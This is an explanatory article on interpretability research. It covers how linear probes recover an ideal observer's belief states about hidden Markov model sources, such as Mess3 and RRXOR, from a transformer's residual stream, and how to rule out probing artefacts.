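# Using linear probes to find a data source's hidden states in a transformer's activations

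## Transformers, hidden Markov models and linear probes

Probing a transformer for the hidden states of its data source is a technique in interpretability research, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks work inside. An experimenter writes down the rules of a random source, trains a transformer (the type of network behind today's large language models) only on the source's output, and then looks for the source's hidden states in the numbers the network computes. The experimenter can check the result against an answer known beforehand. For a source with three states and three symbols, fairly simple arithmetic gives the exact quantity to look for. Researchers usually have little to check a claim about what a language model represents against, because nobody can write down the process that produced the text of the internet.

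### Inside the network

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single symbols. At each position it outputs a next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over positions. The training data includes no labels and no description of where the sequences come from.

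Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same all the way up. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, give 512 as the length in the original transformer; the small networks trained on toy sources make do with far fewer, 64 in one case. Every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running sum is the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out both steps; put together, they give the value at position $i$ after layer $l$ as

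$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}_i^{l} + \text{FFN}_i^{l}.$$

An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one position for one input.

Attention takes a weighted average over vectors computed from the current position and the earlier ones, with weights that depend on how well the positions match. No other component carries information between positions. The feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number, then multiplies the result by a second matrix. In most current models, layer normalisation comes before each block. It shifts and rescales the vector to mean zero and standard deviation one, then applies a learned gain and offset. The unembedding matrix turns the final layer's activation into one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

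The residual-stream view comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). Every block takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another, while the stream itself does no processing. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the stream is therefore the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. If a late layer depends on something an early layer computed, that result must pass through the stream, so researchers look for it there.

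Elhage and colleagues also noted that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating all the vectors, and the surrounding matrices to match, leaves the outputs unchanged, so there is no particular reason for any single number in a vector to stand for anything. A meaningful quantity is more likely to lie along a direction that mixes many of the numbers, and a linear map is the natural tool for finding that direction.

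### A source with hidden states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random source that moves between unseen states and emits a visible token at each step. Its next state depends only on its current one. *Hidden Markov Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses an example that Jason Eisner invented in 2002. A climatologist has no weather records for one Baltimore summer, only a diary listing how many ice creams its owner ate each day. The hidden states are hot and cold, and the tokens are 1, 2 and 3. The first day is hot with probability 0.8. Each later day is hot with probability 0.6 after a hot day and 0.5 after a cold day. The owner eats one, two or three ice creams with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 on a hot day, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on a cold day.

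Suppose the first diary entry is a 3. The probability of a hot day with three ice creams is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the probability of a cold day with three is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Dividing 0.32 by the total gives a 0.94 chance that the first day was hot. The second entry is a 1. The climatologist first allows for a change in the weather overnight, which gives a 0.59 chance that the second day was hot. She then accounts for the 1, which is two and a half times as likely on a cold day, and this lowers the chance to 0.37.

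The pair (0.37, 0.63) is a belief state, which is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states after seeing the tokens so far. An ideal observer knows the rules and reasons without error. The belief state contains all the information the diary gives about the future. The climatologist can use it to calculate that the third day is hot with probability 0.54, and so that the next entry will be 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of about 0.34, 0.40 and 0.26.

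However, the diary never fully determines the weather. No predictor can recover the true hidden state from tokens that do not determine it, so "finding the hidden states" in a network nearly always means finding the belief state.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Two probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point on a line segment, and three as a point in a triangle. In an equilateral triangle of height 1, the distances from any point inside to the three sides add up to 1. If each corner stands for one state, the distance to the opposite side can therefore represent that state's probability. A point at a corner means that state is certain, a point on a side rules out the state at the opposite corner, and the centre gives each state a probability of one third. Four states require a tetrahedron, and the general name for these shapes, for any number of states, is a simplex.

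*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random bit. Its three hidden states are the three positions in this cycle. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point has to infer the current position from the bits.

| Tokens so far | Belief (0 due, 1 due, random bit due) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
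|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

These three beliefs are at the centre of the triangle, the middle of a side and a corner, and they all give the same next-token distribution. A belief state can therefore contain information about later tokens that the next-token distribution does not. An observer of this source can reach only seven beliefs, and their positions in the triangle are the source's belief geometry. Other sources have infinitely many reachable beliefs, which can form very intricate patterns.

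### Why beliefs would turn up in a network at all

The network receives only tokens and is trained only to predict the next one. At the moment shown in the table, it can treat the three cases alike without making its prediction worse. One step later, doing so may make its prediction much worse. After 0, 1 and a random bit, the next token is certain to be 0, but a predictor that had dropped the distinction between the cases and could not recover it would have to guess.

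This argument predates transformers and comes from computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of how predictable chaotic systems are. Shalizi and Crutchfield showed in 2001 that an optimal predictor must distinguish between any two pasts that imply different distributions over the whole future. The theory also shows that predicting a process can require more states than generating it. For example, the cycle above has three states, but predicting it requires seven beliefs.

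The conclusion follows fairly directly for a recurrent network, which carries a single state forward from token to token and can't recover information that the state drops. In a transformer, attention gives later positions access to earlier ones, so a later position could in principle recompute the belief. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion is much less obvious here. They hypothesize that the information must be present somewhere across the layers at each position, so the question calls for experiments as well as a proof.

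The prediction also depends on which HMM is used to describe the source, because infinitely many HMMs can produce the same stream of tokens. For example, splitting "hot" into two kinds of hot day that behave identically would not change the diary, so no network trained on it could tell the two apart. Shai and colleagues say that the beliefs should be about the states of a minimal HMM for the data, which has no such redundant states.

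### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe is a linear map with an offset. It takes an activation $a$ and returns an estimate of the belief state,

$$\hat{b} = Wa + c,$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $c$ a vector. For three hidden states and a residual stream of 64 numbers, that makes 192 weights and three offsets. The experimenter runs the trained network on many sequences without changing it, records an activation at each position, computes the correct belief for each from the rules of the source, and picks the $W$ and $c$ that bring the estimates closest to the correct beliefs. A least-squares probe minimises the squared error alone. A ridge probe adds a penalty on large weights; *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses one to estimate an ideal observer's beliefs about eight hidden states from a language model's residual stream.

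Two scores are in common use. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimated and the correct belief, and its size depends on how spread out the beliefs are to begin with. R² corrects for this by comparing the probe with a lazy rival that always answers with the average belief $\bar{b}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert b - \hat{b} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert b - \bar{b} \rVert^2}.$$

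A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and always predicting the average belief gives an R² of 0. A bad probe can score below 0 on new data. A mean squared error of 0.005 gives an R² of 0.95 if the beliefs have a variance of 0.1, but only 0.5 if the variance is 0.01, so the error is hard to interpret without the variance.

Principal component analysis finds the orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most, called the principal components. Its plots look much like those of a probe, but it has no target, so the beliefs play no part in the calculation. The research organisation Simplex (2025) used it to plot activations and compare them with predicted shapes. If the predicted pattern appears among the first few components, it cannot be a result of fitting a probe. If it does not appear, we can conclude little, because the beliefs may lie along directions that account for very little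 of the variance, and a probe can still find such directions.

Probes come from language research. According to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), perhaps the first such studies date from 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for vision networks in 2016. The language studies mostly used labels from linguistics as targets, such as parts of speech, and researchers had no theory from which to predict how the activations would be arranged. In 2024, Shai and colleagues took the probe's target from computational mechanics instead, which gives an exact belief for every input and the shape that all the beliefs form together.

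A probe counts as having found the beliefs only if its estimates are accurate on sequences that were not used to fit it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) points out that a high R² on held-out data does not by itself rule out a map flexible enough to fit any target. As a check, it shuffles the beliefs among the activations and fits the probe again, which should then fail.

### Present, decodable, used

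A good score invites three different claims, and people slide from one to the next quite easily.

The weakest claim is that the activations contain information about the belief state. The belief state is a function of the tokens so far, so any activation that preserves those tokens contains it in some form, even in an untrained network. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered significant information from randomised networks.

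A probe can directly test the claim that the belief is linearly decodable. (In HMM textbooks, "decoding" instead means searching for the most probable sequence of hidden states.) Computing a belief involves multiplying probabilities and dividing by a total, but a linear probe can only take weighted sums. If it recovers the beliefs accurately, the network has probably already done most of the difficult computation. Pimentel and colleagues, whose 2020 argument Belinkov reviews, disagree with the preference for simple probes because they hold that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is there. That seems right for the claim that the information is present, but a complex probe may also do the computation that the experimenter means to credit to the network.

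A failed linear probe does not show that the beliefs are absent. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It predicts its source perfectly, but its beliefs are not in linear form.

The third claim is that the network uses the belief, meaning that its predictions depend on it. A probe cannot establish this, because the experimenter fits it after training and the network runs the same with or without it. Experimenters can establish it with an intervention, in which they change the activation during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. Among the language studies that Belinkov reviews, such tests gave mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a model's activations using a probe for whether a verb's subject is singular or plural, and the model got better at examples that depend on agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties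 that probes had decoded well, such as parts of speech, and found that the model's performance did not necessarily drop much. Shai and colleagues regarded their results as suggestive of use but did not test it directly.

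## Choosing a data source and computing the geometry it predicts

An experimenter can calculate the probe's target before training the network. The calculation starts from the source's rules and uses only matrix multiplication to give a belief state for every sequence the source can produce. Choosing the source takes more thought, because with some sources a match would be weak evidence, and because many different sets of rules generate exactly the same sequences.

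### The update rule

The climatologist in the ice-cream example updated her belief in two steps, first for the change in the weather and then for the diary entry. Matrices can do both at once. For each token $x$, the experimenter writes down a square matrix $T^{(x)}$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the source, starting in state $s_i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $s_j$:

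$$T^{(x)}_{ij} = \Pr(x, s_j \mid s_i).$$

These are the token-labelled transition matrices. Adding them up over all tokens gives the ordinary transition matrix $T$, which describes the moves alone.

Let the row vector $\eta$ be the observer's belief before the next token. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the new state $s_j$ after token $x$ is the joint probability of $x$ and $s_j$ divided by the probability of $x$. The source was in state $s_i$ with probability $\eta_i$, and from there it emits $x$ and moves to $s_j$ with probability $T^{(x)}_{ij}$. Summing over the possible starting states gives $\sum_i \eta_i T^{(x)}_{ij}$, which is entry $j$ of $\eta T^{(x)}$. The probability of $x$ is the sum of all these entries, $\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The new belief is therefore

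$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The derivation assumes that the next step depends only on the current hidden state, so older tokens matter only through $\eta$. The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to $x$ before seeing it, so computing it for every possible token gives the next-token distribution. For a whole sequence, the experimenter can multiply the matrices in order and divide once at the end.

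The observer also needs a starting belief. If the source has been running for a long time, this should be the stationary distribution $\pi$, the share of time the source spends in each state. It satisfies $\pi = \pi T$.

### Mess3 by hand

Mess3, which Marzen and Crutchfield introduced in 2017, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the source moves, then emits a token that depends on the state it arrives in. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mess3 family with two parameters. The first, $x$ (unrelated to the token $x$), is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. The second, $\alpha$, is the probability that a state emits its own token: A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3. The other two tokens split the remaining probability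 equally.

Shai and colleagues used $x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$. The source then stays where it is with probability 0.9, and each state emits each of the two wrong tokens with probability 0.075. The matrix for A is the matrix of moves times a diagonal matrix that holds each state's chance of emitting A:

$$T^{(A)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.075 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.075 \end{pmatrix}.$$

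The top-left entry of the product is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, the probability of staying in state 1 and emitting A. The entry below it is 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425, the probability of moving from state 2 to state 1 and emitting A. The matrices for B and C follow by symmetry.

The three states are equally common in the long run, so the observer starts with the belief $\eta = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. Suppose the first token is A. The columns of $T^{(A)}$ add up to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, so the entries of $\eta T^{(A)}$ are a third of those values. These entries add up to 1/3, and dividing each by 1/3 gives the new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

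If a B follows, the update is easier to do in two steps. First, the move turns each probability $p$ into $0.9p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.85p$, so the belief becomes (0.7725, 0.11375, 0.11375). These values are then multiplied by the three states' probabilities of emitting B, which are 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075. The products are about 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085, and dividing them by their sum, 0.1632, gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

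The next-token distribution needs one more step. If a state has probability $p$ now, it has probability $0.05 + 0.85p$ after the move, and the chance of its token is $0.075 + 0.775(0.05 + 0.85p)$, which comes to

$$0.11375 + 0.65875\,p.$$

| Tokens so far | Belief in states 1, 2, 3 | Next-token distribution for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| A | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.674, 0.163, 0.163 |
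| A, B | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 0.348, 0.504, 0.148 |
| A, A | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 0.756, 0.122, 0.122 |
| A, A, B | 0.540, 0.423, 0.037 | 0.469, 0.392, 0.138 |

A single B makes state 2 the most probable state after one A, but not after two. As a run of As gets longer, the observer's probability for state 1 levels off at about 0.989, because the source may always have just moved to another state.

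Authors differ on whether the source emits before or after it moves. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (Zubia and Jansen, 2026) uses models that emit first. Under that convention, the belief after a single A is (0.7725, 0.11375, 0.11375) and refers to the state after the next move. For Mess3, the beliefs under the two conventions differ by a linear rescaling, so a linear probe can fit both equally well, but the plotted pattern changes size. The data and the target have to use the same convention.

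### The mixed-state presentation

Each token takes the observer from one belief to another, so the beliefs and the moves between them form a second HMM, called the mixed-state presentation ("mixed state" is an older name for a belief state). Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, build it from a list of beliefs that starts with $\pi$. For each belief on the list, they compute each token's probability and the belief it leads to, add any new beliefs to the list, and repeat until no new ones appear.

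The cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random bit from the earlier example is called Zero-One-Random, or Z1R. Applied to this source, the recipe stops after seven beliefs:

| Belief (0 due, 1 due, random bit due) | Chance of a 0 | Belief after a 0 | Belief after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
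| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | cannot happen |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | cannot happen | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The observer holds each of the first four beliefs at most once. Within three tokens she knows the source's position in its cycle, and from then on she cycles through the last three beliefs as the source cycles through its states.

She stays certain because Z1R is unifilar, meaning that the current state and the emitted token together fix the next state. Mess3 is not unifilar, since any token can accompany any move. According to Jurgens and Crutchfield, an observer of such a source can typically reach infinitely many beliefs, even when the source has only a few states. Their simplest example has two states. In the first state, the source always emits a triangle, and half the time it moves to the second. In the second, it is equally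 likely to emit a triangle and stay or to emit a square and return to the first. After a square, the observer knows that the source is in the first state. After one, two and three triangles in a row, the probability she assigns to that state drops to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and each further triangle lowers it again.

The beliefs also determine the lowest loss that any predictor can reach. For Mess3 this is 1.10 nats (ln 3) on the first token and 0.86 on the second. Jurgens and Crutchfield show that the long-run value can be calculated by averaging the entropy of the next-token distribution along one very long sequence. An experimenter can therefore compare a network's loss with these values to check whether it has learned its source before looking inside it.

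### Why the beliefs form a fractal

The Mess3 update for A keeps straight lines straight, so it maps the whole triangle of beliefs onto a smaller triangle. The smaller triangle's corners are the rows of $T^{(A)}$, each divided by its sum, which gives about (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), (0.374, 0.593, 0.033) and (0.374, 0.033, 0.593). It has about 35 per cent of the original area and lies towards the corner for state 1. The updates for B and C produce two more triangles of the same size, near the other two corners.

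After an A, then, the probability of state 1 is at least 0.374, whatever came before. The same goes for B and state 2, and for C and state 3. Once the first token has arrived, no belief can fall in the region around the centre where all three probabilities are below 0.374. The next update carries this hole into each of the three smaller triangles, and the one after that produces nine smaller copies. Three tokens give 27 little triangles, ten tokens give 59,049. In the limit, the beliefs settle onto a set $\Lambda$ made up of three distorted copies of itself, one for each token:

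$$\Lambda = f^{(A)}(\Lambda) \cup f^{(B)}(\Lambda) \cup f^{(C)}(\Lambda),$$

where $f^{(x)}$ is the update for token $x$. Mathematicians call such a collection of maps an iterated function system, and many well-known fractals come from one.

For this to work, repeated updates have to keep shrinking the triangles. Jurgens and Crutchfield prove that they do, using a distance that compares odds. For two beliefs $\eta$ and $\zeta$, it is the largest value over all pairs of states $r$ and $s$ of

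$$\left| \log \left( \frac{\eta_r}{\eta_s} \cdot \frac{\zeta_s}{\zeta_r} \right) \right|.$$

Updating on a token multiplies the odds in both beliefs by the same factor, so it leaves this distance unchanged. The distance shrinks because the hidden state may move, which blurs both beliefs. For Mess3, a formula due to Birkhoff shows that each token multiplies the distance by at most 0.895, so two observers who start with different beliefs and read the same tokens will come to agree.

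The pattern depends on both $x$ and $\alpha$, so reproducing a published picture requires both values. At $x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, the three triangles overlap because one token is not always enough to reverse a strong belief. If $x$ rises to 0.15, each token always makes its corresponding state the most probable, and the triangles separate. At $x = 1/3$, the next state does not depend on the current one, so only three beliefs are possible after the first token. At $\alpha = 1/3$, the tokens carry no information about the state, and the belief stays at the centre.

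Many sources produce fractals of this kind. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), the sequel to Jurgens and Crutchfield's paper, plots 10,000 beliefs for each of several three-state sources and shows a wide variety of shapes, many of them fractal.

### RRXOR and beliefs that share a prediction

In Mess3, the probability of each token increases linearly with the probability of its state. The next-token distributions are the beliefs shrunk towards the centre of the triangle to about 66 per cent of their size, so each can be calculated from the other. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) notes the same one-to-one match for the sources it combines, which include Mess3. A network that linearly represented only the next-token distribution would therefore pass a Mess3 test perfectly.

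RRXOR separates the two. The source emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ, and then it starts again. It has five hidden states:

- the first random bit is due;
- the second is due and the first was 0;
- the second is due and the first was 1;
- a 1 is due as the XOR;
- a 0 is due as the XOR.

Suppose two observers are certain that the second bit is due, but one is certain that the first bit was 0 and the other that it was 1. Both give even odds to every future token taken alone, but they disagree about the next two tokens together. The observer who saw a 0 expects 00 or 11, while the one who saw a 1 expects 01 or 10.

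A long RRXOR sequence looks like a series of coin flips when its tokens are compared only two at a time. Any two of the three tokens in a cycle are independent, so the structure appears only when all three are considered together. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (Riechers and Crutchfield, 2017) shows that power spectra, which rely on pairwise correlations, miss the structure of even very simple processes.

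For an observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle, the second token has even odds whatever the first one was. If the first two tokens are both 0, the third is 0 with probability 2/3. The zeros were the two random bits with probability 1/3, in which case a 0 must follow, and otherwise the odds are even. Further tokens rule out the wrong positions one by one. The recipe for the mixed-state presentation produces 36 beliefs. In five of them, the observer is certain of the state, and the other 31 occur only while the observer is still working out the position. The 36 beliefs give only eleven different next-token distributions, and ten of the beliefs give even odds.

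### What makes a source a good test

| Source | Hidden states | Tokens | Reachable beliefs | Different next-token distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z1R | 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| RRXOR | 5 | 2 | 36 | 11 |
| Mess3 | 3 | 3 | infinitely many | one for each belief |

A good source predicts an intricate shape, because a linear probe can fit a shape with only a few points even if the network doesn't represent its geometry. Suppose a network gives each belief its own tight cluster of activations. A linear probe reading 64 numbers can map as many as 65 cluster centres to any positions, provided that none of the centres lies in the flat space through the others. A perfect fit to the seven beliefs of Z1R, or even the 36 of RRXOR, could then show only that the network separates the beliefs, not that it arranges them as the theory predicts. Mess3 has far too many beliefs for a probe to fit them perfectly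 this way.

A fractal adds less evidence than its appearance suggests, because the pattern follows from the update rule and must appear wherever activations linearly encode accurate beliefs. It is mainly useful for making errors easy to see, since a probe with small but widespread errors would blur the fine gaps.

The experimenter must also be able to compute the beliefs exactly, which is easy for small sources. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained a network with a context window of ten tokens. Mess3 can produce 88,572 sequences of one to ten tokens, few enough to calculate the belief after every one.

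The last requirement is that beliefs should differ from next-token distributions, which is true of RRXOR but not Mess3. None of the three sources meets every requirement, so it makes sense to use Mess3 and RRXOR together, as Shai and colleagues did.

### Which HMM's hidden states?

Infinitely many HMMs fit the same tokens, as with the two kinds of hot day in the ice-cream example. Zubia and Jansen mention that renaming the hidden states or adding dummy states trivially produces another HMM that fits. Renaming only turns or flips the triangle. Extra states are a bigger problem because they raise the number of dimensions and can add details that prediction does not need. For instance, if an HMM's states also record the last token, its beliefs will always reveal that token, even when it no longer helps predict what comes next.

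Shai and colleagues base their choice of a minimal HMM on the probabilities of all possible future sequences, which depend only on the process and not on any particular HMM. Given a belief $\eta$, the probability that the next $k$ tokens are $x_1, \dots, x_k$ is

$$\eta\, T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_k)} \mathbf{1},$$

a weighted sum of the entries of $\eta$. If the HMM has no redundancy, the calculation also works in reverse, and the probabilities of a few future sequences give $\eta$ as a weighted sum. For Mess3 the three single tokens are enough, while RRXOR needs sequences of up to four tokens.

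The beliefs over a non-redundant HMM's states are therefore a linear function of the beliefs over the states of any other HMM that generates the same data. A network that linearly represents the other HMM's beliefs must also linearly represent the non-redundant ones, but the converse doesn't always hold. This seems to me the best reason to choose the minimal target.

Even a minimal HMM may not be unique. Theorems about uniqueness mostly concern sources whose token depends only on the current state. For these, *Generic identification of binary-valued hidden Markov processes* (2011) proves that, outside an exceptional set of parameters, the only equivalent HMMs of the same size come from renaming the states. The exceptions include every source in which each token has at least two states that emit it with equal probability. Mess3 is such a source, so the theorem does not apply to it. *Learning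 Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (2015) studies minimal HMMs in which two states have the same output distribution. It shows that if every move between states is possible, such an HMM is equivalent to infinitely many others of this kind.

Other three-state HMMs can generate the same sequences as Mess3 if the token may depend on both the old state and the new one, as the matrices $T^{(x)}$ allow. One such HMM comes from a triangle slightly smaller than the full belief triangle, with corners at (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), (0.005, 0.99, 0.005) and (0.005, 0.005, 0.99). Every Mess3 update maps this smaller triangle into itself, so its corners can serve as the states of the new HMM. The new HMM moves between its states with the same probabilities as Mess3, but it emits A with probability 0.85 when it stays in state 1 and 0.92 when it arrives there from state 2. It gives every sequence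 exactly the same probability as Mess3 does, so no amount of data could tell the two apart. After a single A, however, the belief over its states is (0.858, 0.071, 0.071) instead of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

"Minimal" also has two meanings, which *Minimal Realization Problems for Hidden Markov Models* (2014) treats as separate problems. It can mean a genuine HMM with the fewest states, or the smallest quasi-HMM, which can be smaller still because its matrices may contain negative numbers. Zubia and Jansen note that the fast linear methods for shrinking a model may produce negative entries, and that the corresponding problem for probabilistic automata, which are closely related to HMMs, is NP-hard if the entries must remain probabilities. They also prove that deciding whether an HMM has a rival within a given family is computationally hard, even for quite simple families.

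The data determine the optimal predictor more fully than they determine the generator. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove in *Computational Mechanics* that grouping together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the future produces the smallest set of states that predicts as well as possible, and that this set is unique. The data therefore determine which pasts a predictor must tell apart. They also determine the arrangement of the beliefs up to a linear change of coordinates, but not always the corners of the triangle. A least-squares probe fitted to the rival's beliefs would recover the same pattern as one fitted to Mess3's, in slightly different coordinates.

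## Fitting the probe and ruling out artefacts

Once the experimenter has calculated the exact beliefs, the rest of the procedure is short:

1. Train a transformer on sequences from the source until its loss comes close to the calculated minimum.
2. Run the trained network on every sequence the source can produce, up to the length of the context window, and record the activations.
3. Pair each activation with the exact belief for the tokens so far, and fit $b \approx Wa + c$ by least squares.
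4. Plot the estimates in the simplex, colour each point by its correct belief, and compare the result with the predicted pattern.

Shai and colleagues use the three probabilities in a Mess3 belief as amounts of red, green and blue. The colours matter as much as the outline, because a plot could have the right shape with sequences in the wrong places.

The pairing in step 3 is easy to get wrong by one token. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trains networks that read a start marker before the first token, so the activation that predicts token $t$ depends only on the tokens before it. The correct target for that activation is therefore an observer's belief before token $t$ arrives.

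### Repeats, weights and splits

An activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position. The 59,049 ten-token sequences from Mess3 give 590,490 activations, but only 88,572 of them are distinct. For example, the activation at the first token, when that token is A, occurs 19,683 times.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, merge these repeats and then weight each sequence by its probability. Their probe minimises

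$$\sum_n p_n \lVert b_n - (Wa_n + c) \rVert^2,$$

where $p_n$ is the probability of sequence $n$ divided by the length of the context window, so that the weights add up to 1. The weights vary enormously. An eight-token sequence from Mess3 has a 4.5 per cent chance of being all As, while ABCABCAB has a chance of about two in a million. A plain least-squares fit treats the two alike.

The weighted error is the error to expect on new data from the source. The unweighted error counts sequences that rarely appeared in training as much as common ones. Either can be useful, but weighted and unweighted scores can't be compared directly.

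Repeats can also spoil a test on held-out data. If the experimenter fits the probe on a random 20 per cent of the 590,490 activations and tests it on the rest, about 82 per cent of the test activations will have an exact copy in the fitting data. Merging the repeats before splitting the data removes these copies.

With longer sequences, exact repeats are rare after the first few tokens, but neighbouring positions in the same sequence often have similar beliefs and similar activations, so it is safer to put all positions from a sequence in the same split. X splits 800 sequences of 40 tokens into 60 per cent for fitting, 20 per cent for selection and 20 per cent for the final scores.

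In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fit the Mess3 probe to all 9,840 sequences of one to eight tokens, weighting each by its probability. This leaves no unseen sequences of those lengths to test the probe on.

### The Mess3 experiment

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Training took a million steps, each on 64 new ten-token sequences, for a total of 64 million sequences, or about a thousand for each possible one. They took the activations from the end of the last layer, before the final layer normalisation, and fitted an unweighted least-squares probe from them to the beliefs.

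Since the beliefs lie in a triangle, the probe picks out a plane in the 64-dimensional space. The activations formed the predicted fractal when projected onto that plane. The mean squared error was about 0.0004. Fitting the same probe after the final layer normalisation gave an error of 0.0003, so the result does not depend on whether the probe is fitted before or after that step.

With all sequences counted equally, the average squared distance of a Mess3 belief from the centre of the triangle is roughly a third. Both errors therefore correspond to an R² above 0.99, whether the squared errors are summed or averaged over the three states. Emneby and colleagues later fitted a weighted probe to the same network's activations after the final normalisation and got an error of about 0.00009, but interventions along the probe's directions barely changed the network's output.

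The fractal appeared gradually during training. Shai and colleagues fitted a new probe at several checkpoints (saved copies of the network from different points in training), and both the picture and the error improved each time. Checkpoints with lower prediction loss also tended to have lower probe error, for both Mess3 and RRXOR. Riechers and colleagues tracked a transformer and a recurrent network as they learned Bloch Walk, a source that no finite HMM can generate. The root mean squared error fell by more than 80 per cent in the first 20 to 40 of 20,000 training epochs.

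These checkpoints show that the architecture does not produce the detailed pattern before any learning. They are less informative about why probe error and prediction loss fall together. For Mess3, this is partly unavoidable. Because the unembedding is linear, differences between next-token log-probabilities are linear functions of the activation after the final normalisation. If the network predicts well, its log-probabilities are close to the exact ones, and for Mess3 the belief is almost a linear function of the exact log-probabilities. Over three-token sequences, weighted equally, the best linear map from the exact log-probabilities to the belief has an R² of about 0.98.

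Any network that predicts Mess3 well will score about 0.98 at this point, whatever it does in its earlier layers. That score corresponds to an error of about 0.005, or 0.0017 if averaged over the three states. The measured error of 0.0003 is at least five times lower, so the beliefs are closer to a linear function of the activations than good prediction alone would require.

### Held-out sequences and shuffled beliefs

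Shai and colleagues also fitted the probe on 20 per cent of the pairs and tested it on the other 80 per cent, repeating this 1,000 times with new random splits. The fractal was still clear, and the error was similar to the full fit's. This rules out overfitting by the probe, which was already unlikely with 65 adjustable numbers per state and thousands of sequences. It doesn't test the network on new sequences, since training had covered nearly all the possible ones. It also doesn't show that training mattered, because a probe of an untrained network may do well on held-out sequences too.

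Another worry is that a probe could find almost any shape in 64 dimensions by choosing the right projection. To test this, the same researchers randomly shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, again 1,000 times. The refitted probe then mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. This happens because the activations contain no information about the shuffled beliefs, so the best linear map ignores the activations. $W$ shrinks towards zero and $c$ becomes the average belief, which for Mess3 is the centre.

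The size of the effect can be calculated. On the data used for fitting, a least-squares probe that reads $d$ numbers and fits $n$ shuffled targets has an average R² of

$$\frac{d}{n-1}.$$

With 64 numbers in the residual stream and 88,572 sequences, a probe fitted to shuffled targets would score about 0.0007. Such chance fits are a far more serious worry when the residual stream is wide and the dataset is small. Emneby and colleagues also probe Llama-2-7B, a language model with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, using 8,000 prompts and no held-out set. A probe fitted to shuffled targets there would score about 0.51.

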